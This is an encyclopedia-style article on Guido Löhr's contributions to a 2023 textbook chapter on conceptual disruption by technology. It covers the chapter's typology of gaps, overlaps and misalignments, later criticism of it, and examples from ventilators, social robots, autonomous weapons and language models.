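# Guido Löhr and the chapter "Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology" (2023)

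## What is the chapter, and which parts did Löhr draft?

*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (2023), by Hopster, Brey and colleagues, is the last chapter of an open-access textbook on the ethics of new technologies. It is about conceptual disruption, which happens when a technology unsettles the concepts people use to describe and judge the world, and about how philosophers might respond. Its seven authors were all at Dutch universities when it came out. Jeroen Hopster, an ethicist at Utrecht University, led the writing. Guido Löhr, a philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who works on language, social life and technology, drafted two of the five sections.

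The standard example in this field is the mechanical ventilator, a machine that pumps air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe unaided. Hopster and Löhr (2023) give the fullest account in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*. Ventilators improved in the mid-twentieth century, and by the 1960s doctors could keep some people with severe brain injuries breathing indefinitely. Medicine had no precedent for such patients. Their brains showed no significant activity and they responded to nothing, yet their hearts kept beating. Doctors and families did not know whether to call them dead or alive. The answer affected whether surgeons could take their organs for transplantation and whether switching off the ventilator would be killing or letting die.

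A medical committee took up the problem. As van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues (2023) recount in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, the committee considered several ways of classifying these patients, including a new definition of death, and the ethical consequences of each. It proposed a new notion, brain death, and rules on how doctors and families should treat a brain-dead patient. People could still use "dead" and "alive" as before in other cases. Hopster and Löhr regard the ambiguity as resolved at that point, which is a little generous, since some families and philosophers still dispute that a brain-dead patient is dead. But the story does show a machine creating a need for a new concept.

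A concept, here, is what people use to sort things into kinds and to reason about them. Philosophers often write concepts in capitals, so DEATH is the concept and "death" is the word. A conceptual scheme is the whole network of linked concepts that a community uses. The ventilator caused so much trouble because DEATH is linked to KILLING, to PATIENT and to the duties of doctors, so doubt about one spreads to the others.

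Van de Poel and colleagues define conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept, which may prompt its revision. People who think the challenge through can also decide to keep the old concept or make it more precise. The usual symptom is what Löhr called classificatory uncertainty in a 2022 article, which means that people are no longer sure what the concept applies to. In the final chapter, Hopster and colleagues allow that the challenge can affect a whole conceptual scheme as well as a single concept.

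Social disruption, by contrast, is a change that prevents important parts of social life from going on as before. The introduction's main example is the contraceptive pill. Women could delay pregnancy or decide against children, the share of women studying law and medicine rose, and people married later, including those who never took the pill. Social disruption often changes concepts too, but it need not, and concepts can be disrupted without social disruption. In a footnote, Hopster and colleagues give the example of the Archaea, single-celled organisms that biologists once counted among the bacteria and then placed in a major group of their own. Biologists had to redraw their basic divisions of living things, but society at large was not disrupted. The footnote covers this in only a sentence, but one clear case is enough to separate the two notions. Hopster and colleagues also grant that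 when a society changes, the conceptual level "may not always be the most salient or interesting one".

### The book and its authorship notes

Open Book Publishers published the textbook *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, edited by van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, on 5 September 2023. Four case studies follow the introduction, on social media and democracy, social robots, climate engineering, and artificial wombs. Each covers what the technology does to society, which concepts it disrupts, and what new problems it raises in theory and practice. The chapter by Hopster and colleagues comes next, on pages 141 to 162, and draws on all four case studies for its examples.

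Löhr is a contributing author of three chapters: the introduction, the chapter on social robots and the last chapter. The introduction and the last chapter both list each author's contribution in a footnote on the opening page.

| Section | Subject | First version by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Opening examples | Stefan Buijsman |
| 1.2 | Social disruption | Jeroen Hopster |
| 1.3 | Conceptual disruption | Guido Löhr |
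| 1.4 | Intercultural outlook | Elena Ziliotti |
| 1.5 | Research agenda | Ibo van de Poel |
| 6.1 | Introduction to the final chapter | Samuela Marchiori |
| 6.2 | Types of conceptual disruption | Guido Löhr |
| 6.3 | Causes of disruption, and modes of conceptual change | Guido Löhr |
| 6.4 | Conceptual engineering | Kevin Scharp |
| 6.5 | Implications for the ethics of technology | Philip Brey |

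Hopster coordinated the contributions to the final chapter, outlined its structure and did the final editing. Michael Klenk and Björn Lundgren commented on and modified the text. Van de Poel coordinated and edited the introduction. Hopster also contributed to Section 1.3 of the introduction, and Brey supplied some of its examples. In both chapters all the authors approved the final version.

These notes show who started each section, but not who wrote any given sentence. Löhr can fairly be credited with drafting the book's account of what conceptual disruption is, what types it has and what causes it. But quoting a line from Section 6.2 as his personal view would be a mistake, because at least three other people worked on the text afterwards. Scharp started the material on conceptual engineering (the deliberate assessment and changing of concepts), and Brey started the closing agenda. Löhr's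 only credited role in those two parts was approving them, as every co-author did.

The sources of a few ideas are clearer. Hopster and colleagues cite an article that Löhr published alone in 2023 for the claim that disruptions usually affect clusters of related concepts, and his solo article of 2022 for the claim that a disruption need not end in conceptual change. The chapter's best-known idea is the division of disruptions into gaps, overlaps and misalignments. In a gap, people have no fitting concept for a new thing; in an overlap, they have several competing ones; and in a misalignment, they have one that seems to fit but clashes with their values. The book cites a joint manuscript by Hopster and Löhr as the source of this division. Hopster and Löhr took the terms "gap" and "overlap" from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, and added misalignment themselves.

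### From workshop talk to journal article

Hopster and Löhr first presented their joint work publicly on 31 March 2022, at an online workshop they had organised. Their abstract is in the programme, *Conceptual Engineering and Socially Disruptive Technologies* (2022). They wrote that most conceptual engineers start from concepts they judge undesirable and try to improve them. They wanted to describe a different starting point, in which the existing concepts are unstable and people step in to stop them from degrading. Gaps, overlaps and misalignments do not yet appear in the abstract. Brey and Lundgren, who later co-authored the chapter with them, were on the programme the same afternoon. Brey introduced the research programme behind the event, and Lundgren asked whether philosophers can engineer concepts that last.

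The journal *Philosophy & Technology* received the manuscript on 9 August 2022. The textbook came out thirteen months later and cites it as unpublished. The journal accepted the article on 29 September 2023 and put it online on 18 October, six weeks after the book came out, so most of the book's first readers could not consult the fuller defence of its typology. The manuscript also changed after it was submitted, since the printed article discusses an open letter on AI from the spring of 2023. The book may therefore draw on an earlier version.

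Hopster and Löhr also state in the article who contributed what. Hopster came up with the idea of conceptual adaptation, which means changing concepts so that they keep working in new circumstances. Löhr contrasted it with amelioration, which means improving deficient concepts. Both wrote and edited the final text.

### The programme behind the chapter

The textbook came out of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a Dutch research programme led by Brey at the University of Twente. The Dutch education ministry funds ESDiT through its Gravitation scheme, which is run by the national research council, NWO. According to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*, ESDiT was awarded €17.9 million over ten years and was the first philosophy project the scheme had funded. The universities of Twente, Delft, Eindhoven, Utrecht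 and Wageningen lead the consortium.

Conceptual disruption was part of the programme from the start. When the grant was awarded, Brey described the programme's main innovation as the idea that technology challenges basic concepts and values, which researchers must therefore update before using them to study technology. In the final chapter, Hopster and colleagues say they want to put conceptual disruption "on the map" of academic scholarship because ethicists of technology had neglected it more than they had social disruption.

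Section 6.5, which Brey drafted, turns that ambition into an agenda. The authors ask ethicists to revise their own concepts as well as judge new technologies. They base this on the view that key philosophical concepts, such as NATURE, AGENCY, MIND, JUSTICE and LIBERTY, are historically contingent. Some societies have lacked them, and their meaning varies among those that have them. The authors say that this is a historical observation and doesn't show whether one concept is better than another. They therefore add a further premise, that concepts always have flaws and that social change can make an old concept less useful. Their example is sexual ethics since the 1960s. They write that, with secularisation and contraceptives, most people concluded that purity and chastity were outdated and that trust, openness and respect suited modern relationships better. They offer no evidence for this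 claim, and many religious communities would not recognise themselves in the description.

The historical precedents are stronger. Environmental philosophers extended moral standing beyond human beings and introduced the concept of sustainability. Hobbes and Locke introduced natural equality, and the social contract tradition and liberalism built on it. The concept of privacy, which dates from the late nineteenth century, let philosophers study a side of human autonomy they might otherwise have missed. These cases support the claim that philosophy has advanced by changing its concepts, but they give less support to the claim that technology now forces such changes, because the authors do not trace any of the three to a technology. The authors rely on the case studies in the rest of the book to support that second claim.

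Hopster and colleagues leave much of the agenda open. They do not settle which criteria should be used to judge a concept deficient, who may legitimately change it, or how a new concept would spread through a whole society. Because a disruption always affects a particular community's conceptual scheme, there is also the question of where one community's scheme ends and another's begins, which they leave unanswered.

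They also suggest that researchers might observe conceptual change by studying large collections of text. In one method they cite, a program represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. It does this separately for texts from different periods, and the researcher then measures how much a word's numbers differ between periods. Another method, which researchers have tried on energy technologies, tracks how often texts address particular values over time. The authors claim only that changes in concepts have "some correlation" with changes in wording. This caution is justified, because a word may keep appearing near the same words while people revise what it covers, or appear near new ones merely because it has become topical. The chapter contains no such analysis of its own.

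### What followed

In October 2022, before the book appeared, Löhr, Hopster, Herman Veluwenkamp and Sebastian Köhler invited papers for a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. They asked, among other things, when people should resist conceptual changes that technologies induce, and whether technological disruption of concepts differs from any other kind. ISPR's *Conceptual Engineering and Socially Disruptive Technologies* (2022) reproduces the call. The four editors' introduction, *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering*, followed in December 2024. They present the issue as a meeting of two fields, with AI and genetic engineering as the sources of disruption and conceptual engineering as a way to address it.

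Löhr has since returned to the theme with Robin Hillenbrink, a member of ESDiT at Twente, in a five-page article, *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?* (Hillenbrink and Löhr, 2026). They again start with the ventilator, then add autonomous weapons as a challenge to the concept of responsibility and gene editing as a challenge to the concept of health. They emphasize that technologies that upset familiar concepts also push people to rethink their moral norms and values.

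The programme is due to run until 31 December 2028, according to TU Eindhoven's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT)*. It now teaches conceptual disruption to doctoral students. A February 2026 course in Utrecht, with Hopster as one of two coordinators, had a day scheduled for criticisms of the approach, including intercultural ones (4TU.Ethics, *LC6 Conceptual Engineering, Social Disruption, and Technology*). A track on conceptual disruption was also planned for a joint conference in Wageningen that November (4TU.Ethics, *Registration Conference Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times open*, 2026). Brey now takes a broader view. The abstract of his April 2026 lecture, which Gertz (2026) circulated in *University of Twente Philosophy Lecture*, lists conceptual disruption as one of five kinds of technological disruption, alongside institutional, relational, moral-normative and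 epistemic disruption.

Most of this activity comes from people inside the programme, but Ratan Sarkar of Tezpur University in India, who is outside it, reviewed the textbook in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. In his review, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, Sarkar (2025) calls the textbook a landmark and thinks the three types of disruption are a real advance on vague talk of crisis. He credits the types to Hopster alone, but the pages he cites for them, 19 to 22, are in Section 1.3 of the introduction, which Löhr drafted.

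Sarkar mainly criticizes the book for Eurocentrism. Most contributors work at Dutch universities, and he finds the passages on Ubuntu, Māori and Buddhist thought so brief that they risk tokenism. Van de Poel and colleagues had conceded in the introduction that the book was not immune to this problem. Sarkar also doubts that policymakers could turn the conceptual analysis into concrete rules, and he wants a worked-out method for studying conceptual disruption empirically. Section 6.5 already lists such a method among the questions still to answer.

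## What kinds of conceptual disruption are there, and what causes them?

The chapter's three types of disruption (gaps, overlaps and misalignments) differ in how well people's existing concepts fit a new thing. Crootof and Ard used "gap" and "overlap" for the law, where a new technology can fall outside every existing rule or under several at once. Hopster and Löhr added misalignment, which differs from the other two in that people can use a misaligned concept without hesitation and still have a problem.

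### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Hopster and colleagues speak of a gap when people lack the concepts to describe a new technology or to evaluate its effects. Their discussion of the artificial womb, a device in which a foetus would develop outside the body, fits this definition, though they do not call the case a gap. After forty weeks someone would take the baby out. People might call this "giving birth", but giving birth involves two living beings and here there is only one, so Hopster and colleagues think a separate concept could help. The gap may not be deep, since people already count a caesarean section as a birth and could stretch the concept BIRTH again.

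Van de Poel and colleagues illustrate conceptual overlaps with genetically modified tomatoes. Many people in the West treat "natural" and "artificial" as opposites, yet both words seem to apply to such a tomato, because it grows on a plant and is partly a human design. The choice of word matters because people tend to think of natural things as healthy but also wild and dangerous, and of artificial things as less healthy but safer, more regulated and somebody's responsibility. The tomato is a striking example, but such overlaps are common, since farmers have shaped plants and animals by selective breeding for a very long time. The authors suggest that the distinction may no longer be useful.

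The example of misalignment comes from democratic theory. The demos is the people entitled to govern themselves, usually the citizens of a state, and the public sphere is where they debate politics. Social media give citizens and non-citizens equal access to online debates that shape the political agenda. Hopster and colleagues conclude that this has severed the link between DEMOS and PUBLIC SPHERE. People can still talk about "the public debate" as fluently as before, and the problem appears only when someone asks who ought to have a say. Van de Poel and colleagues add that in many African communities political debate happens on foreign-owned platforms with very weak national checks, which makes the separation harder to overlook.

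The definition of misalignment varies between the three texts. In the final chapter, a misaligned concept fails to express the values that its users would want it to express on reflection. In the introduction, a concept can also be out of line with other concepts, which suits the demos example better. In their journal article, Hopster and Löhr compare a concept with its users' overall goals, "prudential, moral, etc." This standard is much looser, because a company's goals are often prudential, and a concept might serve them well while clashing with everyone else's values. The final chapter's definition avoids this problem, but it leaves open how to find out what a community would endorse on reflection.

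Hopster and Löhr do not present the list as complete. In a footnote they mention "conceptual appropriation" as a possible fourth type.

### Where the types blur

People can disagree about which type a case belongs to. One person may say that a concept is missing where another says that two existing concepts conflict. Hopster and colleagues acknowledge this and offer no test for settling it. They propose to treat a gap, overlap or misalignment as a sign of conceptual disruption, and they grant that disagreement about particular cases might remain even with fuller criteria. The types are therefore useful for describing a problem but weak as a classification, because two researchers counting the overlaps in the same cases could not expect to get the same number.

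The concepts that technology disrupts were often unsettled already. Philosophers have always argued about what it is to be human, and the chapter's authors count HUMAN among what W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested concepts", whose interpretation remains permanently in dispute. Similarly, artificial wombs and devices that help the heart pump make people ask where the body ends, though arguably no one had drawn that line clearly before. People had managed without it, but they would need it to decide whether a third party who switched off an artificial womb had violated someone's bodily integrity.

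Hopster and colleagues note that more precision is not always better, since a vague concept leaves people room to adapt it to the context, and overlapping concepts can each be useful in a different field. But they think some situations call for a clear concept, such as climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. It is very hard to say who would be responsible for the results, yet so much is at stake that people need a workable notion of responsibility.

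RESPONSIBILITY also shows why a disruption rarely affects only one concept, a point that comes from Löhr. Anyone who revises it for climate engineering has to reconsider AGENCY and CONTROL too. Similarly, reproductive technologies affect MOTHER, FATHER and PARENT together with BIRTH and PERSONHOOD. In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts* (2025), Van de Poel, the book's lead editor, draws a practical lesson from this kind of dependence. He argues that people can design specific concepts but run into practical and moral problems when they try to design generic ones. To change a generic concept, they have to intervene in the larger set of concepts around it.

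A disruption can also end with people keeping the concept they had. Social media have made it hard to say where the democratic public sphere is, because national borders no longer mark its limits. Hopster and colleagues suggest that the concept is still adequate and that people now have several competing conceptions of it. They take this distinction between a concept and its conceptions, or particular interpretations, from the political philosopher John Rawls. People can share the concept of justice but hold different conceptions of it, such as Rawls's own "justice as fairness".

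In a solo article, *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023), Löhr asked which of the two technology changes. The question matters for the whole project because, if technology changed only conceptions, people would just be arguing about how best to interpret shared ideas, as they always have. In the chapter, the authors think some of the book's examples are best understood as new conceptions, while others, such as removal from an artificial womb, may call for a new concept. They allow that a challenge to a conception can count as conceptual disruption, but insist that it does not disrupt a concept. This makes the term very broad, and they give no rule for telling when a new interpretation has become a new concept.

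The public sphere example also illustrates both misalignment and, a few pages later, a concept worth preserving. These uses are compatible if social media broke the link between PUBLIC SPHERE and DEMOS but left PUBLIC SPHERE itself intact. The problem would then lie in a relation between concepts, which the final chapter's definition does not describe well because it refers to one concept and its users' values.

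### What causes disruption

The book is mainly about technology, which for Hopster and colleagues covers more than machines. Machines work as part of larger systems that include institutions and habits, and this can make the cause of a disruption hard to identify. For example, no one has yet used technology to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight away from it, but the technology is already associated with visions of human control over the climate. If those visions are unsettling people's idea of nature, it is not clear that a technology is the cause.

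Hopster and Löhr mention war, fake news and environmental hazards as other possible causes, and note that technology plays a significant part in all of them. People can also disrupt concepts on purpose. In his 2022 solo article, *Linguistic Interventions and the Ethics of Conceptual Disruption*, Löhr argues that good moral or scientific reasons for changing a word's meaning do not by themselves justify lobbying for the change. Advocates also have to take into account any social and conceptual disruption it would cause, and he proposes a first set of norms for them. His argument implies that conceptual engineers, who are meant to repair disrupted concepts according to the book, could also disrupt them.

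"Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology" discusses only one cause besides technology at any length: contact between cultures. In Ubuntu, an African tradition of thought, the moral community can include ancestors and future generations. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu wrote that Western debates about whether the unborn have rights would leave a traditional African "nonplussed". Contact between the two traditions gives people in each a reason to rethink their concepts.

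Whether a technology disrupts concepts depends on the concepts people already have. Hopster and colleagues give the example of a community with animist beliefs, whose members already ascribe agency to artefacts, so a robot that blurs the line between animate and inanimate would not disturb their concepts much. Likewise, granting legal rights to a river disrupts the traditional Western idea of a legal person, but it seems much less disruptive to Māori thought, which pays more attention to the ties between people and their environment.

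The general claim is plausible, and the Māori example has some support in the work the authors cite. The animist example is more speculative because the authors cite no study of how people in an animist community respond to robots, and someone who thinks tools have agency might still be startled by one that talks.

Conceptual disruption can also vary within a society. Hopster (2024) later applied all three types to marginalised groups, whose experiences others may dismiss because these groups have too little share in the concepts people use to make sense of their lives. Philosophers usually attribute this to gaps, but Hopster argues that overlaps and misalignments also contribute, and that a new technology's effects on what people can understand and express can differ between groups.

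Some conceptual change involves no disruption. Hopster and colleagues call change "loud" when a disruption prompts it. Loud change may be superficial, such as a name for a new device, or it may affect concepts as basic as ORGANISM, as when biologists build synthetic organisms. Change is "silent" when people carry a concept into a new area, as they did with "digital democracy" and "genetic privacy". The old concept may gradually change in meaning, but nobody faces a gap, overlap or misalignment, "at least not obviously so". The qualification is needed because later work by two of them treats a very similar concept in the opposite way.

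### Marchiori and Scharp's criticism

Samuela Marchiori and Kevin Scharp, who each drafted a section of the chapter, have published the most detailed criticism of its account. They presented an early version to colleagues in the ESDiT programme in April 2022, more than a year before the book came out. In *What is conceptual disruption?*, Marchiori and Scharp (2024) first object to the definition of disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept. They point out that in a conceptual gap, a new thing may fall outside every existing concept, so the conceptual scheme as a whole is inadequate even though no concept has its meaning challenged. This is a fair objection to the wording, but it weakens the chapter's overall view less, because the chapter goes on to say that the challenge can affect the whole scheme.

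Marchiori and Scharp also reject the idea that disruption consists in uncertainty. In 2022, Löhr stipulated that conceptual disruption means a challenge to, or interruption of, how people intuitively classify things, which leaves them unsure when a word or concept applies. Marchiori and Scharp acknowledge that he meant this only for that article and that their criticism might not apply to him, but they test it as a general definition because so few others exist.

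Their first counterexample is the exoplanet, a planet that orbits a star other than the sun. Astronomers defined planets as bodies orbiting the sun, so they agreed that these objects were not planets, moons or anything else familiar. They needed a new concept but were not uncertain, so uncertainty is not necessary for disruption. A defender of Löhr could answer that exoplanets disrupted nothing, since astronomers coined the word they needed and carried on. The example succeeds only if a missing concept counts as a disruption even when it troubles nobody. It does not count against the chapter either way, because Hopster and colleagues had said only that disruptions "frequently" produce uncertainty.

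Marchiori and Scharp argue that uncertainty is not sufficient either, citing a 2011 experiment in which physicists seemed to measure neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, moving faster than light. Physicists were unsure whether the neutrinos had done so until they traced the result to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. This example is weaker because the physicists doubted a measurement but knew what would count as moving faster than light. Löhr's stipulation concerns doubt about when a concept applies, and it requires that the doubt result from a challenge to people's classifications.

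Another objection is that Löhr's wording covers only classification. Ordinary logic has a rule that if A is true, and either B or C is true, then either A and B are both true or A and C are both true. Quantum mechanics led some philosophers to doubt this rule. Marchiori and Scharp count that as a disruption of the concepts AND and OR, which people do not mainly use to sort things into kinds.

They object mostly to the name "overlap". BROWN and DOG overlap, because some dogs are brown, and this causes no problem. They prefer the word "conflict" because overlapping concepts cause trouble only when they are incompatible. Van de Poel and colleagues had already written in the introduction that an overlap might be unproblematic if the concepts do not conflict. But "conflict" makes the problem plain, and it also covers cases in which a single concept is at odds with the facts.

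#### A rival definition

Marchiori and Scharp define conceptual disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of a concept, a cluster of concepts or a conceptual scheme. Normal functioning here is the pattern in which people use a concept for certain purposes in certain situations. They combine this with the idea of a constitutive principle, a claim built into a concept. For example, "Dogs are animals" is a constitutive principle of the concept DOG. If someone sincerely denies it, listeners have some reason to suspect that this person means something else by "dog". Such principles can be false. The everyday concept of time includes the assumption that two events are simultaneous for everyone or for no one. Physicists have shown this to be wrong, but the concept still works in daily life.

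With these tools they can separate disruption from conceptual change, which happens when people add or drop a concept or alter a constitutive principle. The same test could help with Löhr's question about concepts and conceptions, because a new interpretation that left the constitutive principles unchanged would be only a new conception. People would still have to agree on which principles are constitutive, and for a concept like JUSTICE they probably would not. The appeal to functioning has a similar weakness. Van de Poel argues that generic concepts have no well-defined function, and if he is right, it will often be hard to tell when something has interrupted a concept's functioning.

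Marchiori and Scharp then sort disruptions by level and by severity, meaning how urgent conceptual change is. A whole conceptual scheme can have gaps but not conflicts, while clusters and single concepts can have either. They call a disruption mild if nobody is unsure which concept to use, moderate if people are unsure but can get by with a stopgap, and severe if no stopgap will do. They therefore use uncertainty to grade disruptions, although they had removed it from the definition.

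PRIVACY is the chapter's example of a moderate disruption. Photography and the sensationalist press created a need for the concept, but until then people could more or less make do with concepts such as dignity and anonymity. Hopster and colleagues cited privacy as a precedent but left out this technological trigger. Marchiori and Scharp also treat INFORMATION PRIVACY as filling a gap. They say people could already express the idea with older concepts, but it had become important enough to deserve its own. It is hard to see how this differs from GENETIC PRIVACY, which the chapter lists as a silent change, so whether a case counts as filling a small gap or silently extending a concept appears to depend on who classifies it.

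#### Was the ventilator a gap or an overlap?

The ventilator, the field's standard example, has been classified in two ways. According to Marchiori and Scharp, Hopster treated it in *What are socially disruptive technologies?* (2021) as causing an overlap between LIFE and DEATH, while Löhr said in 2022 that it caused a gap, because it led to the new concept BRAIN DEATH. By the time they wrote together, Hopster and Löhr had settled on a gap. Marchiori and Scharp propose that both happened, one after the other.

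| Stage | How doctors told the dead from the living | A ventilated patient with no brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Before ventilators | Unaided breathing and heartbeat, which gave the same answer | No such patients |
| After ventilators | The same two signs, which now gave different answers | Dead by one sign and alive by the other (conflict) |
| After experts redefined DEATH | Brain activity | Dead, but with no name for a dead patient whose heart beats (gap) |
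| After the new concept | Brain activity | Brain-dead |

They find the same order in astronomy. New instruments revealed many bodies like Pluto beyond Neptune, which clashed with the assumption that there are only a few planets. In 2006 astronomers redefined PLANET to exclude these bodies, and then introduced DWARF PLANET for the objects this left without a label.

This explains how Hopster and Löhr could both have been right about the ventilator, but it is less secure as history, and Marchiori and Scharp say that they are idealising. In their sequence, experts first redefine DEATH and then find a name for the leftover patients. But van de Poel and colleagues describe redefinition as only one of the options before the medical committee, and Hopster and Löhr deny that the solution improved DEATH at all. The order of the steps, and therefore the label for each, depends on which account of the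 medical debate is correct.

Marchiori and Scharp leave misalignment for later work, saying only that it would involve an inconsistency between a concept's constitutive principles and people's values or social norms. Their alternative therefore does not yet cover all three types.

Neither Hopster nor Löhr seems to have published a direct reply. In their 2026 article, Hillenbrink and Löhr still write that technologies challenge existing concepts, but add that these technologies create situations that "our conceptual frameworks can no longer fully explain". This wording allows for gaps where no single concept is challenged. Two of the chapter's other co-authors have returned to the related idea of social disruption. In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) propose a new definition of these technologies,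 meant to identify those that deserve ethical analysis because they are socially disruptive.

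## What does the account say about robots and AI?

Robots and AI are a harder case than the ventilator, because people have not settled what the machines are or how to treat them. Doctors have had since the 1960s to get used to the ventilator, but philosophers still disagree about how to classify that case. The final chapter covers social robots, which are built to interact with people, and Section 1.3 of the introduction adds voice assistants, drones and self-driving cars. Only the companion article by Hopster and Löhr discusses language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

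### Social robots

Hopster and colleagues find all three types of disruption in social robots, starting with an overlap. People perceive these robots as alive in some sense but know that they are not, so both "alive" and "lifeless" seem to apply. This example is less convincing than the genetically modified tomato, to which both competing concepts really do apply. Someone who sees a robot as alive while knowing better has a misleading impression, as with an optical illusion, and need not be unsure which concept is correct. The chapter's definition of an overlap requires that uncertainty.

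The gap concerns moral status. A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for its acts, and a moral patient is a being that others can wrong. The standard models are reflective humans for agents and sentient animals for patients. Hopster and colleagues think there is arguably some reason to give intelligent machines a positive moral status, but neither model fits them. One proposal they mention is the "relational status" advocated by the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, which depends more on how people relate to a robot than on what goes on inside it. Another is to recognise degrees of moral status. Löhr explored a similar idea in 2022, arguing, according to an abstract on the directory PhilPeople, that people have reason to ascribe entitlements even to non-sentient robots they work with.

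All of this assumes that machines deserve some moral status. Someone who thinks they deserve none can say that a robot, like a toaster, is neither an agent nor a patient, and that no concept is missing.

Hopster and colleagues illustrate misalignment with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's warning that treating robots as humanlike could disrupt government and the economy. People could easily extend MORAL PATIENT to humanoid robots, but on her view this would clash with their other concepts and values. Hopster and colleagues introduce their conclusion with the words "Assuming this view". This qualification is important because a defender of robot rights could use the same definition to argue that a concept of moral patient which excludes robots is the misaligned one.

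In the introduction, van de Poel and colleagues add an example from Ubuntu philosophy, in which people develop as persons through interdependent relationships with others. They hold that humans cannot have such relationships with robots, so robots that displace human company would make personhood harder to achieve. This looks more like a social disruption than a conceptual one, because the Ubuntu concept of a person stays the same while people have more trouble living up to it.

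### Voice assistants, drones and self-driving cars

Van de Poel and colleagues illustrate conceptual gaps with people's mixed reactions to voice assistants and humanoid robots. People can feel upset when someone kicks a robot or abuses a voice assistant. This would make sense if the machine were a person or an agent, but people have traditionally reserved those concepts for humans. Critics also want companies to design voice assistants more responsibly, because many have female voices and answer insults politely, which could encourage misogyny. Persons deserve empathy, but it seems wrong to treat a person as something to design. Van de Poel and colleagues conclude that people arguably lack a concept for things that both arouse sympathy and need responsible design.

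But people already combine these attitudes towards dogs. They sympathize with a dog that someone kicks, and they blame breeders for producing flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. The combination is therefore less new than the chapter suggests, although dogs can certainly suffer and it is far from clear that voice assistants can. The chapter concedes in a footnote that there is a gap only if both reactions are appropriate, and adds that one might speak of an overlap instead if the sympathy is misguided. It is not obvious why this would be an overlap, since only one concept would fit if the sympathy were mistaken.

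Drones and self-driving cars are the chapter's main example of misalignment. People usually think that someone is responsible for an event only if they had control over it. Suppose that a military drone selects its own targets and hits civilians by mistake. The commander and the designers may all have lacked control over the attack, and the drone cannot be responsible because it has no awareness of what it does. The result may be a responsibility gap, a case in which an autonomous system does harm and nobody is properly responsible. Despite its name, this is a misalignment rather than a conceptual gap, because people have the concept RESPONSIBILITY and know how to apply it, but find the result unacceptable.

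Andreas Matthias drew attention to responsibility gaps in 2004. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, repeats one of Matthias's examples, an office elevator that learns from traffic patterns how to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting is expensive. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the elevator had learned. Löhr stresses that in a real gap nobody is responsible, as opposed to cases where somebody is responsible but investigators cannot identify them.

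Some philosophers deny that such cases are gaps and regard them as accidents, for which people should not expect to blame anyone. In the best-known real case, the courts did hold someone responsible, contrary to what the theory might suggest. In 2018 Elaine Herzberg became the first person to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car's human driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. A believer in responsibility gaps could reply that the courts held the driver responsible only for being the nearest human.

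Van de Poel and colleagues describe two solutions. The philosopher John Danaher proposes changing people's values by giving up the conviction that responsibility gaps are always bad. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead keep those values and revise the concept CONTROL. Their notion of "meaningful human control" is meant to keep autonomous systems under human control so that humans remain responsible for them. Calling the case a misalignment does not settle whether to change the values or the concept. Even if people can redesign so broad a concept, a loose enough definition could make a commander responsible on paper for an attack that nobody could have stopped.

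### The open letter and robot love

In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. The signatories warned that laboratories were racing to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control, and that the effects on society could be catastrophic.

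A group of AI ethicists replied to the letter through the DAIR Institute, which studies the harms of AI. They argued that talk of utopia or apocalypse exaggerated what the systems could do and deceived people into thinking a sentient being was behind the text. They also objected that the letter "misattributes agency", and wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

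Hopster and Löhr suggest restating this charge as one of conceptual misalignment. People can easily call a language model an agent, but the word suggests that the model has other capacities and responsibilities too. Developers could exploit this to divert responsibility from themselves, which conflicts with the aim of holding them accountable. Hopster and Löhr add that agency may not be enough for responsibility, which arguably also requires a humanlike capacity to respond to reasons. They thought the AI systems of the time lacked this capacity, so ascribing agency to such systems could produce a responsibility gap. The solution they list is to preserve a human-centred conception of agency.

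The weak step in the argument is from calling AI systems agents to excusing their developers, because calling something an agent does not usually excuse the people behind it. Employers answer for much of what their employees do at work, even though employees are agents. The open letter asked for a pause in training, which only the laboratories could carry out, so its signatories were not excusing developers. Hopster and Löhr do not discuss this, and they cite no evidence that people blame developers less when they think of AI systems as agents.

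The same article treats love between humans and robots as an overlap. On a behaviourist view, a robot that talks and acts like a human lover does love. On an intention-centred view, it also needs the right emotions, motives and intentions. Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank take the second view and argued in 2017 that the robots of the day did not qualify. Hopster and Löhr expect the robot industry to promote the behaviourist view, since it would benefit if its products counted as capable of mutual love. They then write that conceptual engineers might follow Nyholm and Frank and favour a "behaviorist" understanding. This must be a slip, because Nyholm and Frank argue for the opposite, and the article's table lists the intention-centred conception as the one to preserve. The label "overlap" is also doubtful, because an overlap involves two concepts and these are two conceptions of one concept, LOVE.

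### What the labels settle

Between them, the introduction and the article give AGENCY, or the closely related AGENT, all three labels.

| Example | Label | What someone has to accept first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants and humanoid robots | Gap | Sympathy for the machine and demands for responsible design are both appropriate | van de Poel and colleagues |
| AI in general | Overlap | AGENT and OBJECT both fit | Hopster and Löhr |
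| Language models | Misalignment | Developers are accountable and their models are not | Hopster and Löhr |

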